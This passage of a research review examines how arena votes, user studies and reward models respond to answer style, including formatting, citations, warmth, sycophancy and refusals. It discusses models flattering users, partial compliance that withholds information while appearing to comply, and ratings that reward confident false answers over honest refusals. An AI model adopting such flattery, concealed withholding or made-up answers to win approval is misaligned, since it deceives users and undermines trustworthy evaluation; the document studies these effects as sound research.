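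Cheng and colleagues applied the score to five preference datasets totalling more than 400,000 examples. One came from Chatbot Arena and another, PRISM, from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. In all five, preferred answers were on average less human-like than rejected answers to the same prompts. The difference was largest in PRISM, which contains many questions about values and politics, but even there it was only about 4%. (The paper's text assigns PRISM's higher average score to the preferred answers, which contradicts its conclusion and is presumably a slip.) Greetings were an exception, with preferred answers about 3% more human-like.

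Human-like tone differs from warmth. Cheng and colleagues built a warmth score in the same way, by comparing speakers such as "the friend" and "the mentor" with "the stranger" and "the dictator". Its correlation with HumT was 0.45, so the two share only about a fifth of their variation. HumT responds strongly to "I" and other pronouns, and it is lower for long, analytical text. An answer could be very enthusiastic about a holiday plan without using "I". This difference doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because the preferred answers also scored lower on warmth.

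A more important difference is that Cheng and colleagues compared plain averages, without adjusting for length or for which model wrote the answer. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make code asynchronous. The losing answer, from LLaMA 13B, begins "No problem, I can help you with that!", and the winning one, from an early Claude model, begins by listing ways to do it. Most users would choose the second because it answers the question. If weak models tend to open with pleasantries and strong ones with content, voters will appear, on average, to dislike human-like tone even if they don't care about it.

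A small experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original's on 500 prompts. The less human version won 40% of the comparisons and the original 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. One annotator preferred an answer for being "more human and friendly", while another complained of "bestie vibes" in an explanation of why the sky is blue that opened by praising the question. Some people evidently like this manner and others find it grating, so warmth doesn't always win votes. Arena's regression is better evidence about the average voter, because it at least compares tones while accounting for model strength and length.

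### Vocabulary and formatting in French votes

The largest published regression with features beyond length and markdown uses votes from Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues started with 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner, from a July 2026 release. They analysed only the text on screen at the time of the vote, because some users kept chatting afterwards. The full regression covers the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, on answers by 116 models. Its variables are length, five counts of formatting elements, three readability formulas, two measures of vocabulary variety and two of sentence structure.

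The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, or 0.8. Longer texts repeat more words, so this ratio falls as an answer grows. The second measure avoids most of this problem by sliding a 50-word window through the text and averaging the ratios from each position. This average was almost unrelated to length in these data.

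On this second measure, an answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied than its rival's had 16.8% higher odds of winning. The corresponding figures were 11.0% for bold text, 8.3% for length, 6.8% for headers and 3.3% for emoji, while lists made no statistically clear difference. One standard deviation corresponds to about 27 rating points for vocabulary variety and about 18 for bold text. Vocabulary variety predicted votes better than length here, but neither LMSYS nor Scale AI controls for it, and it is not among this report's six features.

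Variety still raised the odds by 11.7% when Zilinskas and colleagues ignored common function words, and by 13.3% when they ignored capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names. The association was much stronger in comparisons between longer answers (16.5%) than between shorter ones (4.5%). It is hard to say what voters were responding to. An answer may use a wider range of words because it is more elegantly written, uses precise technical terms or covers more ground, and the last two are arguably reasons to prefer it.

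Bold is not the only feature whose apparent effect shrinks once the regression includes the identity of the models.

| Feature | Change in odds without model identity | Change in odds with model identity |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Bold | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

Long sentences seem to appeal to voters nearly as much as bold text when the regression omits model identity. Almost all of this effect disappears when the regression controls for which model wrote each answer. Models that win more often also write longer sentences, but a given model doesn't do noticeably better when its sentences are longer. This is a good reason to be cautious about HumT, whose averages correspond to the middle column. The right-hand column is also imperfect, because if a model always writes in the same style, the regression counts the effect of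 that style as part of the model's strength.

Adding all the covariates moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard by default corrects only for length and formatting. In July 2026, that correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Like the correction for formatting alone, the full adjustment did not bring the ranking closer to capability benchmarks. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.635 for the fully adjusted one, and agreement rose on only one of the six other benchmarks. Again, none of the differences is statistically clear. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium are missing from the Epoch comparison, so these data cannot show whether the most striking changes were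 improvements.

The regression with model identity and formatting classified 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and all the language measures raised that only to 64.2%. Many models have similar scores, so a feature that changes the outcome of very few votes can still move a model by dozens of places if the advantage it gives is consistent.

### Citations, relevant and irrelevant

A citation should help a reader check a claim, so a preference for cited answers could be reasonable. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether voters care if the citation supports the claim. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between March and May 2025, in a section of Chatbot Arena where all the models could search the web. Users preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers that cited more sources (0.209). Citing technical sites, community platforms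 and social media was associated with more wins, and citing Wikipedia with fewer. After looking at some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events.

To check the citations, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, such as factual questions, recommendations and analysis, and downloaded the cited pages. After dropping conversations whose pages they could not retrieve, they had 780 conversations with more than 20,000 web documents. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split every answer into pairs of a claim and its attached link. The model then compared each claim with the linked page and classified the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the output. The researchers counted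 the supporting, contradicting and irrelevant pairs in each answer and added the counts to the Bradley-Terry regression.

The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, as one would expect if they saw the links but rarely opened them.

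This is the most direct evidence from arena votes that merely looking well sourced wins an answer support, but it comes from a small sample and an automatic check. If Gemini sometimes labelled a supporting page as irrelevant, or the reverse, its errors would make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. Answers with more claims are usually longer and carry more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect length. For some of the irrelevant citations, the model had inferred slightly more than the page supported, which a user could easily miss even after opening the link.

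When Miroyan and colleagues entered a search-equipped model in Arena's ordinary text section, they turned off its inline citations so that the links would not influence the votes. Arena's search ranking uses the plain Bradley-Terry regression by default and has no protection against this influence.

Researchers voting on scientific answers behaved differently. In SciArena, users ask about the research literature and two models reply with citations to papers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported 20,832 votes in *SciArena* and repeated the citation analysis with another AI checker, o4-mini.

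| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Visitors to a public website | Researchers, including 102 recruited experts |
| Sources | Each system searches the web itself | Both models receive the same 30 passages |
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
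| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |

On SciArena, extra citations by themselves barely helped an answer, and citations that didn't support the answer lost it votes. The obvious explanation is the voters' expertise. Each of the 102 recruited researchers had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training, and people who know a field can often tell from a paper's title that it is irrelevant. Their votes were also consistent, since a second expert who judged 400 of the comparisons agreed with the first 82% of the time. On Search Arena, three experts agreed with users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties.

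But several other things changed along with the voters. On SciArena both models worked from the same retrieved passages, so a model could not gain much by finding more sources than its rival. Zhao and colleagues also had the models write plain text and used another model to remove any remaining formatting, so voters saw fewer surface features. The biggest problem for the comparison is that they counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together. If the expert voters penalised contradictions heavily and ignored irrelevant papers, the combined coefficient would still be negative. Running one checker with the same three labels on both sets of answers would remove this ambiguity, and having non-experts vote on SciArena's answers would show how much of the difference is due to expertise.

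Either way, the results suggest that the appeal of irrelevant citations depends on who is voting and how easily they can check. They don't support a general claim that people can't tell good citations from bad ones. Most questions on general-purpose arenas probably come from people who don't know the answer, so Search Arena is likely the better guide to voting there.

### Different voters and different tasks

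All these coefficients are averages, so they can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose flattery adds 0.3 to the log-odds for half of the voters and subtracts 0.3 for the other half. The pooled coefficient would be close to zero, and adding a flattery covariate would leave the leaderboard almost unchanged, even though flattery influenced every vote. A model that flattered only the people who enjoy it would gain an advantage, and the regression's estimate of its strength would include that advantage.

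The effect of code blocks on Compar:IA also depended on the task. In the regression with formatting alone, they had no detectable effect across all votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts by task, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. These figures are only indicative, because the sorting used simple keyword rules that left about a third of the prompts unclassified. Bold text helped most in answers about politics and government (63.7% per standard deviation) and much less in answers about education (15.0%). On Search Arena, the coefficient on length for simple factual questions was less than half its overall value.

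The effect of bold also depended on the length of the conversation. About one Compar:IA vote in nine came after more than one message from the user. In the full regression, bold raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user voted after a single exchange but by only 3.1% in longer conversations. The effect of vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters may form a first impression from layout, then rely on it less once they have seen how a model handles corrections and follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue, so longer conversations may involve different people or tasks.

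*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, out of 13,383 users in the data. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall one was only 0.04, and for 57% of the users it was below 0.1. The paper concludes that the overall leaderboard is actively misleading for most people who use it to choose a model.

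The data don't fully support this conclusion. The average user in the sample had submitted 59 different prompts, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared about six times per user. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of around 20 percentage points. A ranking built from such win rates will be mostly noise and would correlate poorly with the overall ranking even if every user had the same taste.

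The paper's own results support this. Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which every model starts with the same score and gains or loses points after each vote. Under Elo, the average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43, compared with 0.04 under the Bradley-Terry model. Both calculations used the same votes from the same users, so the users' tastes can't explain the difference. Gârbacea and colleagues think that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. Greater sensitivity to noise is at least as plausible an explanation, since Bradley-Terry estimates can become extreme when a model has won or lost all of its few votes, whereas an Elo score can't move far from its starting point in six votes.

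A simple check would be to rank the models separately from two halves of the same user's votes. If the two rankings matched each other but not the leaderboard, the user would have a distinct taste. The main analysis doesn't include this check. It does show that the topics and writing style of a user's prompts help predict that user's ranking, with an error 35% lower than that of a simple average for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry. This suggests that some of the differences are real, but the test covered only 18 users, and Gârbacea and colleagues chose the design of their prediction models by how well they did on those same users.

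If tastes do differ, they may not differ along the usual demographic lines. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the preference for human-like tone in PRISM varied by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models, and found no statistically significant differences.

### What vote regressions can and cannot show

A covariate corrects fully for a feature only if it measures the feature accurately. AI labels for tone, or for whether a page supports a claim, contain errors. Let $u_i$ again be the true difference in flattery between two answers, and let the classifier report $w_i = u_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is random error. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the variation in $w_i$, among answers by the same models, that comes from $u_i$. Leaving the other covariates aside, the regression then estimates the effect of flattery as roughly $\lambda d$ instead of $d$, and the strength that it reports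 for model $m$ is roughly

$$\beta_m + (1 - \lambda)\,d\,a_m$$

In the earlier example, model A was 30 points worse than B but gained 52 points from its compliments and led by 22. A flattery covariate with $\lambda = 0.6$ would remove about 31 of the 52 points. A would then trail by 9 points, which is the right order but understates the true gap of 30. A small coefficient on an AI-labelled feature may therefore mean that voters hardly care about the feature or that the labels are poor, and collecting more votes won't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing a sample of the labels with human judgements would give an estimate of $\lambda$.

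Even a perfectly measured style feature can correlate with something else that affects votes. On Compar:IA, models that used more bold, lists and headers also had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but we can't tell from the votes whether the formatting raised the ratings. The same problem arises within a single model, which may write cheerfully when the task is easy and flatly and cautiously when it has no good answer. The cheerful answers will then win more often because they are better, and including the model's identity in the regression doesn't correct for this. Zilinskas and colleagues list correctness, refusals and prompt difficulty among the factors that vary with presentation and that their regression omits.

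Search Arena's citation analysis goes further than the others on this point because it measures part of an answer's substance as well as its appearance. Irrelevant links have a positive coefficient, which is hard to explain as a reward for good sourcing because such links give the reader no evidence for the claim. An equivalent test for confident tone or hedging would need data on which answers were correct. None of these analyses has such data, and none measures confidence, hedging or flattery separately.

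Vote regressions are still useful for finding features worth testing in experiments, and they use votes from real users asking their own questions, which most experiments lack. The difference between short and long conversations on Compar:IA is an example of a regression result that an experiment could test. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that if layout works mainly as a first impression, randomly adding or removing it without changing the content should change more votes after one exchange than after several.

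## Experiments and usage logs on confidence, warmth and refusals

Unlike a vote regression, an experiment can separate an answer's style from its quality, because the researchers choose the wording and randomly assign who sees each version. Most of the studies below do this for confidence, warmth or refusals. One of the others counts Arena votes, and another uses chance variation in usage logs. It also matters which studies checked whether the answers were correct, because preferring the kinder of two equally good answers is not a mistake, and neither is disliking a needless refusal.

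### Confident tone and unnoticed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people overlook more mistakes when an answer sounds confident. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things, and set the tone with hidden instructions. One was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and two more asked for simple or complex language. Three groups of crowd workers then judged 1,500 answers. One group rated overall quality, one marked errors, and one rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

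The models wrote a new answer under each instruction, so the facts could change along with the tone. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the crowd's error rates with their own. The crowd missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The uncertain tone also led the crowd to report more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

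This study did measure correctness, but the researchers knew their own hypothesis and could see each answer's tone while they checked it. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the main comparison excludes refusals. If the models mostly refused the harder requests, the remaining cautious answers were to easier ones, which would explain some of their accuracy. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals doesn't change the conclusions much.

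Crowd workers seem to let their general impression of an answer influence their judgement of its details, which may explain why tone affects their judgement of facts. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers displayed a model's answer to one prompt under a different one. This made the answer irrelevant but its statements no less true, yet the crowd workers marked more factual errors in it. General impressions may also explain why separate scores for accuracy didn't significantly help the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment, where crowd workers, experts and language models compared answers with deliberate flaws.

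Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This alone doesn't show that an assertive tone raises quality ratings, since a good answer may deserve to sound confident. Answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality ratings, which is stronger evidence, although some of them were probably less informative too. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive, but the comparison is weak evidence because models from different companies differ in many other ways.

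The study didn't test the small hedges that current assistants use, such as "probably". *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that came closer, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced users' confidence in a model and their reliance on it.

### Warmth without agreement

Hedging can also make an answer more likeable. Psychologists call a speaker conversationally receptive when they show that they have considered the other person's view, whether or not they agree with it. Receptive speakers hedge their claims, stress common ground, acknowledge the other perspective and put things positively. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that receptiveness is easily mistaken for sycophancy.

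They illustrate the difference between receptiveness and sycophancy with a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad. If the model replies that it can understand the appeal but sees important flaws, it is being receptive and keeps its own judgement. If it replies only that it likes the poem, it shows little receptiveness but is sycophantic, because it has changed its verdict to suit the user. Tone and verdict can therefore vary separately, so a study of warmth has to hold the verdict fixed.

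Automatic tests of sycophancy often don't separate a warm tone from agreement with the user. Several of these tests measure validation, positivity, indirect advice or acceptance of the user's framing. Isley and colleagues applied them to replies from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose top comment said the poster was in the wrong, and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite that comment to be more receptive without changing its verdict. According to an AI check, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The sycophancy scores still rose sharply, and the tests marked almost every rewrite as validating the user. An arena that built a flattery covariate from such a test would penalise models for telling users politely that they were wrong.

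Isley and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 200 participants to test whether people like this manner. Each participant read five posts from a set of 100 and judged whether the writer had been in the wrong. They then saw two replies side by side in random order, an original and its receptive rewrite, both saying the writer was in the wrong. Half of the originals were human comments and half came from language models. In the table below, positive numbers favour the rewrite.

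| Outcome | Human original, raw | Human original, equal length | Model original, raw | Model original, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in quality (7-point scale) | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Which reply the writer would listen to (−2 to +2) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Whom the participant would ask for advice (−2 to +2) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the equal-length columns, Isley and colleagues regressed each difference in ratings on the difference in word count and estimated the rating difference for two replies of the same length. This adjustment barely changes the estimates because the rewrites added only 6.5 words to the average human comment and removed 0.6 from the average model answer. Controlling for length would therefore leave almost all of the advantage in the model's score.

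The large effect for human comments is weak evidence about leaderboards. Some of these comments were hostile (one told a parent to grow up), so much of the gain probably came from removing insults. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Terra may also have made the comments more fluent. The effect for model answers is much smaller, even though rewriting raised their measured receptiveness by nearly as much (2.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for human comments). The original model answers were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human comments, and the more receptive the original was, the less strongly people preferred the rewrite. Extra politeness therefore probably wins few votes on a leaderboard where every model is already polite. But a small advantage can change ranks if it is consistent, as the calculations for Compar:IA showed.

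Participants preferred gentler human comments even when they did not side with the writer. In the 61.9% of judgements where they agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the gain in quality for human comments was even larger, at 1.66 points. For model answers the gain was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so it is unclear whether these participants rated the rewrites as higher in quality. They still preferred the rewritten answers on the other two questions.

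The study didn't measure correctness, and moral advice often has no agreed answer. Because both replies gave the same verdict, participants can't have been rewarding agreement with the writer. Isley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in which people also preferred replies that put less blame on the user. So a vote for a gentle answer can reflect its manner, its verdict or both. A gentle manner may even make the advice more useful if people are more willing to listen to it, but participants in this study only guessed how the writer would react.

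The rewriting instructions were to acknowledge why somebody acted as they did, which is different from telling them they asked a great question. The result therefore also doesn't show how many votes a compliment wins.

Making an answer warmer can unintentionally change its verdict. Isley and colleagues measured this by giving a model each case twice, once in the writer's own words and once as a neutral account of "Person A". A score of 0.5 means the model was equally lenient in both versions, and a higher score means it was more lenient towards the user. Telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answers first and then revised them to be more receptive, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, respectively. Experimenters who want to vary only warmth should therefore rewrite a finished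 answer.

### Refusals, correct answers and false ones

Refusals have a much larger effect on votes. *LLM content moderation and user satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. According to the summary in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%. (The higher figure is presumably below 50% because many votes are ties.) This reduces the odds of an outright win to less than a sixth of their previous value. By comparison, LMSYS's coefficient for length implies that one extra standard deviation of length raises the odds by about 28%.

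Pasch made no causal adjustment, so the figure includes any other weaknesses of models that refuse often. If both models refuse the same request, neither is likely to win, which also lowers the win rate of refusals. The votes also don't show whether a refusal was appropriate. Someone who asks a harmless question and gets a lecture has good reason to vote for the other answer. Most of the penalty probably comes from the missing answer, and only some of it from the phrasing.

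Nahar and colleagues compared refusals with answers known to be true or false. They took 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of general questions with reference answers, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer and a false one to each, in a similar format. The researchers checked the answers by hand and kept a question only if two other models both classified the false answer as not implying the correct one. Each of the 599 participants then rated 18 replies, each to a different question. None, two or four of the replies were refusals, depending on the participant's group.

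Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. The reported differences imply averages of about 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on the scale from 1 to 5. They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people may prefer a concrete answer even when they recognise it could be wrong.

Most of this has a simpler explanation, which is that many participants evidently believed the false answers, at least in part, and an answer you believe is naturally more satisfying than no answer. The average accuracy rating was 3.50 and the gap between correct and false answers was 0.82, so the false answers scored about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. A better test of the stronger claim would use only false answers that a participant had rated as inaccurate, and check whether they still satisfied that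 person more than a refusal did.

Either explanation is a problem for rankings, because a false answer would probably beat an honest "I'm unable to answer that question". It was reasonable to dislike the refusals, since every question had a known answer, which other participants saw, and a better model could have given it. But ratings like these would reward a model that doesn't know the answer for making one up.

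Giving a reason for refusals helped when they were rare. The reason was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. With two refusals among the 18 replies, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, and the difference was not statistically clear. Even the best-received refusals scored about a point lower than the false answers.

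Participants rated the definite answers of a system that sometimes admitted ignorance as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Their overall opinion of the system was no worse either, except among people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who preferred the system that always answered. These people were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. An arena records reactions to single answers, so occasional refusals may lower a model's score more than people's opinion of the whole system would justify.

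### Ways of saying no

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared four kinds of refusal with a full answer.

| Strategy | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details, and never mentions that it is holding anything back |
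| Full compliance | Answers the request completely |

The 480 participants rated 3,840 replies in all. Each request came with either a harmless or a harmful motive for them to imagine. A person asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend a particular group. The request had the same neutral wording in both cases.

Participants liked full answers best and direct refusals least. Among the types of refusal, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirection ranked in between, with explanations rated slightly higher, especially on transparency. This ranking is consistent with an earlier study by Wester and colleagues (2024), which found brief, unexplained refusals particularly frustrating.

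These replies differ in content as well as phrasing. Partial compliance gives the user some information, so people may like it for that reason. Zheng and colleagues also say that it creates an "illusion of compliance". It may be popular partly because users who don't realise that the model is withholding something have less reason to be annoyed. The researchers didn't measure whether the replies were correct.

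The ratings also don't show which refusals were justified. The imagined motive had a negligible effect on how people rated the replies overall, and even participants playing someone with harmful intentions preferred full answers. Their judgements of what was ethically appropriate also depended strongly on what the model had just done. Training a model only on ratings like these would teach it to help with everything. The six reward models and AI judges in the study often gave opposite ratings. They tended to score partial compliance lowest, and several ranked direct refusals first when the motive was harmful.

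### RAW: chance refusals in usage logs

In all these experiments, people rated replies to requests that weren't their own. Kireyev instead studied real users, with a method called RAW (Refusal Aversion in the Wild). Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model sometimes refuses a prompt in one conversation and answers it in another. If chance alone decides which user gets the refusal, RAW can compare the two users as if they had been randomly assigned in an experiment.

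RAW analyses the log of one model at a time, in six steps:

1. Select conversations in which a moderation classifier gives the opening message a risk score above 0.01. Harmless messages score close to zero, and most refusals occur among the rest.
2. Have an AI judge label the model's first reply as a refusal ($T = 1$) or not ($T = 0$).
3. Record whether the user then writes again ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$).
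4. Convert the opening message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The embedding and the risk score together form $X$.
5. Train one statistical model to predict from $X$ how likely a refusal was, $\hat{e}(X)$, and another to predict how likely the user was to continue after getting an answer, $\hat{m}_0(X)$. Each conversation gets its predictions from models trained on other conversations.
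6. Compare what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer.

The quantity of interest is the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that the model actually refused. With $n$ conversations, of which a share $p_T$ are refusals, Kireyev's estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n\,p_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[T_i\big(Y_i - \hat{m}_0(X_i)\big) - (1 - T_i)\,\frac{\hat{e}(X_i)}{1 - \hat{e}(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat{m}_0(X_i)\big)\right]$$

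The term with $T_i$ compares each refused user's behaviour with the prediction for an answered user. The term with $1 - T_i$ corrects the predictions by checking them against users who did get an answer, giving more weight to those whose prompts the model was likely to refuse. (This is the version in Kireyev's worked example. The formula in the main text is the one for the average effect on all conversations, which doesn't match the stated aim.)

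In the worked example, ten conversations with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo contain the same prompt, which asks for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. After one of the refusals, the user left. The predicted chance that this user would have continued after an answer was 29.3%, and the model refused 16.32% of the conversations in this log, so the conversation contributes $(0 - 0.293)/0.1632 \approx -1.80$ to the average. The user who got the episode also left, despite a predicted 37.1% chance of continuing. That prediction was too high, so this conversation contributes about $+2.24$. The average over all 36,410 conversations is $-0.134$, meaning that a refusal lowered the chance that the user would write again by 13.4 percentage points.

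Kireyev applied RAW to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Four models appear in two different samples, which gives 19 combinations of model and log, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals clearly made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Here are some of the estimates:

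| Model | Sample | Effect of a refusal (percentage points) | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky prompts | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general traffic | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky prompts | −2.9 | Yes |
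| Koala-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −3.1 | No |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky prompts | −0.2 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky prompts | +8.2 | No |

Among Koala's risky prompts, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only 3 points less likely after adjusting for the prompt. People who send the riskiest prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. The two results for GPT-4o also show that the effect of a refusal depends on who is using the model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how annoying their refusals are.

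RAW assumes that, among people who send near-identical prompts, nothing else affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. This is very plausible for exact copies of a prompt but less certain for close paraphrases, because a small difference in wording might both affect the model's response and reflect a more determined user. Kireyev therefore reports a sensitivity analysis like the one described earlier for omitted features. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal.

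I would worry more about the outcome than about that assumption.

Users who leave a conversation haven't always left the service. In the GPT-4 Turbo log from the worked example, 92.9% of conversations came from an internet address with more than one conversation. Someone who pastes a refused prompt into a new chat counts as lost, even though they are still trying. Kireyev states that RAW covers only what happens within a conversation. Users who continue a conversation aren't always satisfied, either. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

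RAW doesn't measure correctness or whether a refusal was appropriate. All the prompts come from the riskier prompts in the logs, where refusing to help may be reasonable even if some users leave.

The study does provide slight evidence that phrasing matters. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo lost 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. This fits the experiments in which people disliked curt refusals most, although the model may have given its shortest refusals to different kinds of request than its longer ones.

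Kireyev points out that the same method could work for any property that varies by chance when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, including hedging, length and formatting. It would suit an arena well, because comparing a model's hedged and unhedged answers to near-identical prompts would keep the model's identity fixed. It wouldn't work for a model that always hedges, just as RAW couldn't give a precise estimate for Llama 2 13B Chat, which refused 68% of its risky prompts.

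### What random assignment adds and what paid studies miss

When people are randomly assigned the version they see, model strength and question difficulty can't explain the difference in ratings. The receptiveness experiment compared each rewrite with its own original, so a preference for the warmer version can't be due to stronger models being warmer.

Random assignment shows only that something in the text caused the difference. The facts, the amount of information or the fluency may have changed along with the tone. Researchers have to check that the other features stayed the same before attributing an effect to one of them, and ideally compare several independent rewrites.

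Paid participants also have little at stake. A false answer about health or law did no harm to the people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, and a refusal didn't leave them with an unsolved problem. Real users might care more about both, so it is hard to say which way the comparison would shift. Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that participants kept to their assigned motives. The four experiments described in detail here all recruited people through Prolific and mostly showed them replies prepared in advance, with no chance to rephrase a question or argue. This leaves out real behaviour such as that of the GPT-3.5 Turbo users who kept retrying.

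An arena could combine the advantages of both approaches. Its visitors ask their own questions, and the site could randomly show some of them a version of one answer with hedges removed or a compliment added, and leave those votes out of the ranking. It could also add or remove links at random to test the appeal of Search Arena's irrelevant citations. The site would also have to check the answers' accuracy, as Arena already does for its factuality ranking, to find out whether the altered wording had helped a wrong answer win.

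## Tests of reward models and AI judges on rewritten answers

Reward models and AI judges are easier to experiment on than people because they can score thousands of altered answers at little cost. Researchers usually test them with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of that feature if nothing else important changed.

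### Rewriting an answer twice

One way to test for a stylistic bias is to have a language model add or remove the feature in an existing answer, then compare the scores of the rewrite and the original. However, language models also correct typos and smooth the grammar, even when told to change nothing else, so a higher score for the rewrite may be due to those edits.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting the rewrite. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Starting from an answer without the feature, a language model adds it and then, in a second pass, takes it out again. The researcher sets the original aside and compares the two rewrites, which both carry the rewriter's traces. If $R$ is the reward and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is answer $y$ rewritten to have the feature ($w = 1$) or lack it ($w = 0$), the effect for that answer is

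$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

If an answer already has the feature, the model removes it and then restores it. Again, $\delta$ is the reward with the feature minus the reward without it. The estimate is the average of $\delta$ over many answers.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that shouldn't matter at all, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They planted typos in the reviews that did and left the others clean. This is one of their examples, with typos in 30% of the words:

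| Version | Opening words | Begins with a vowel? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
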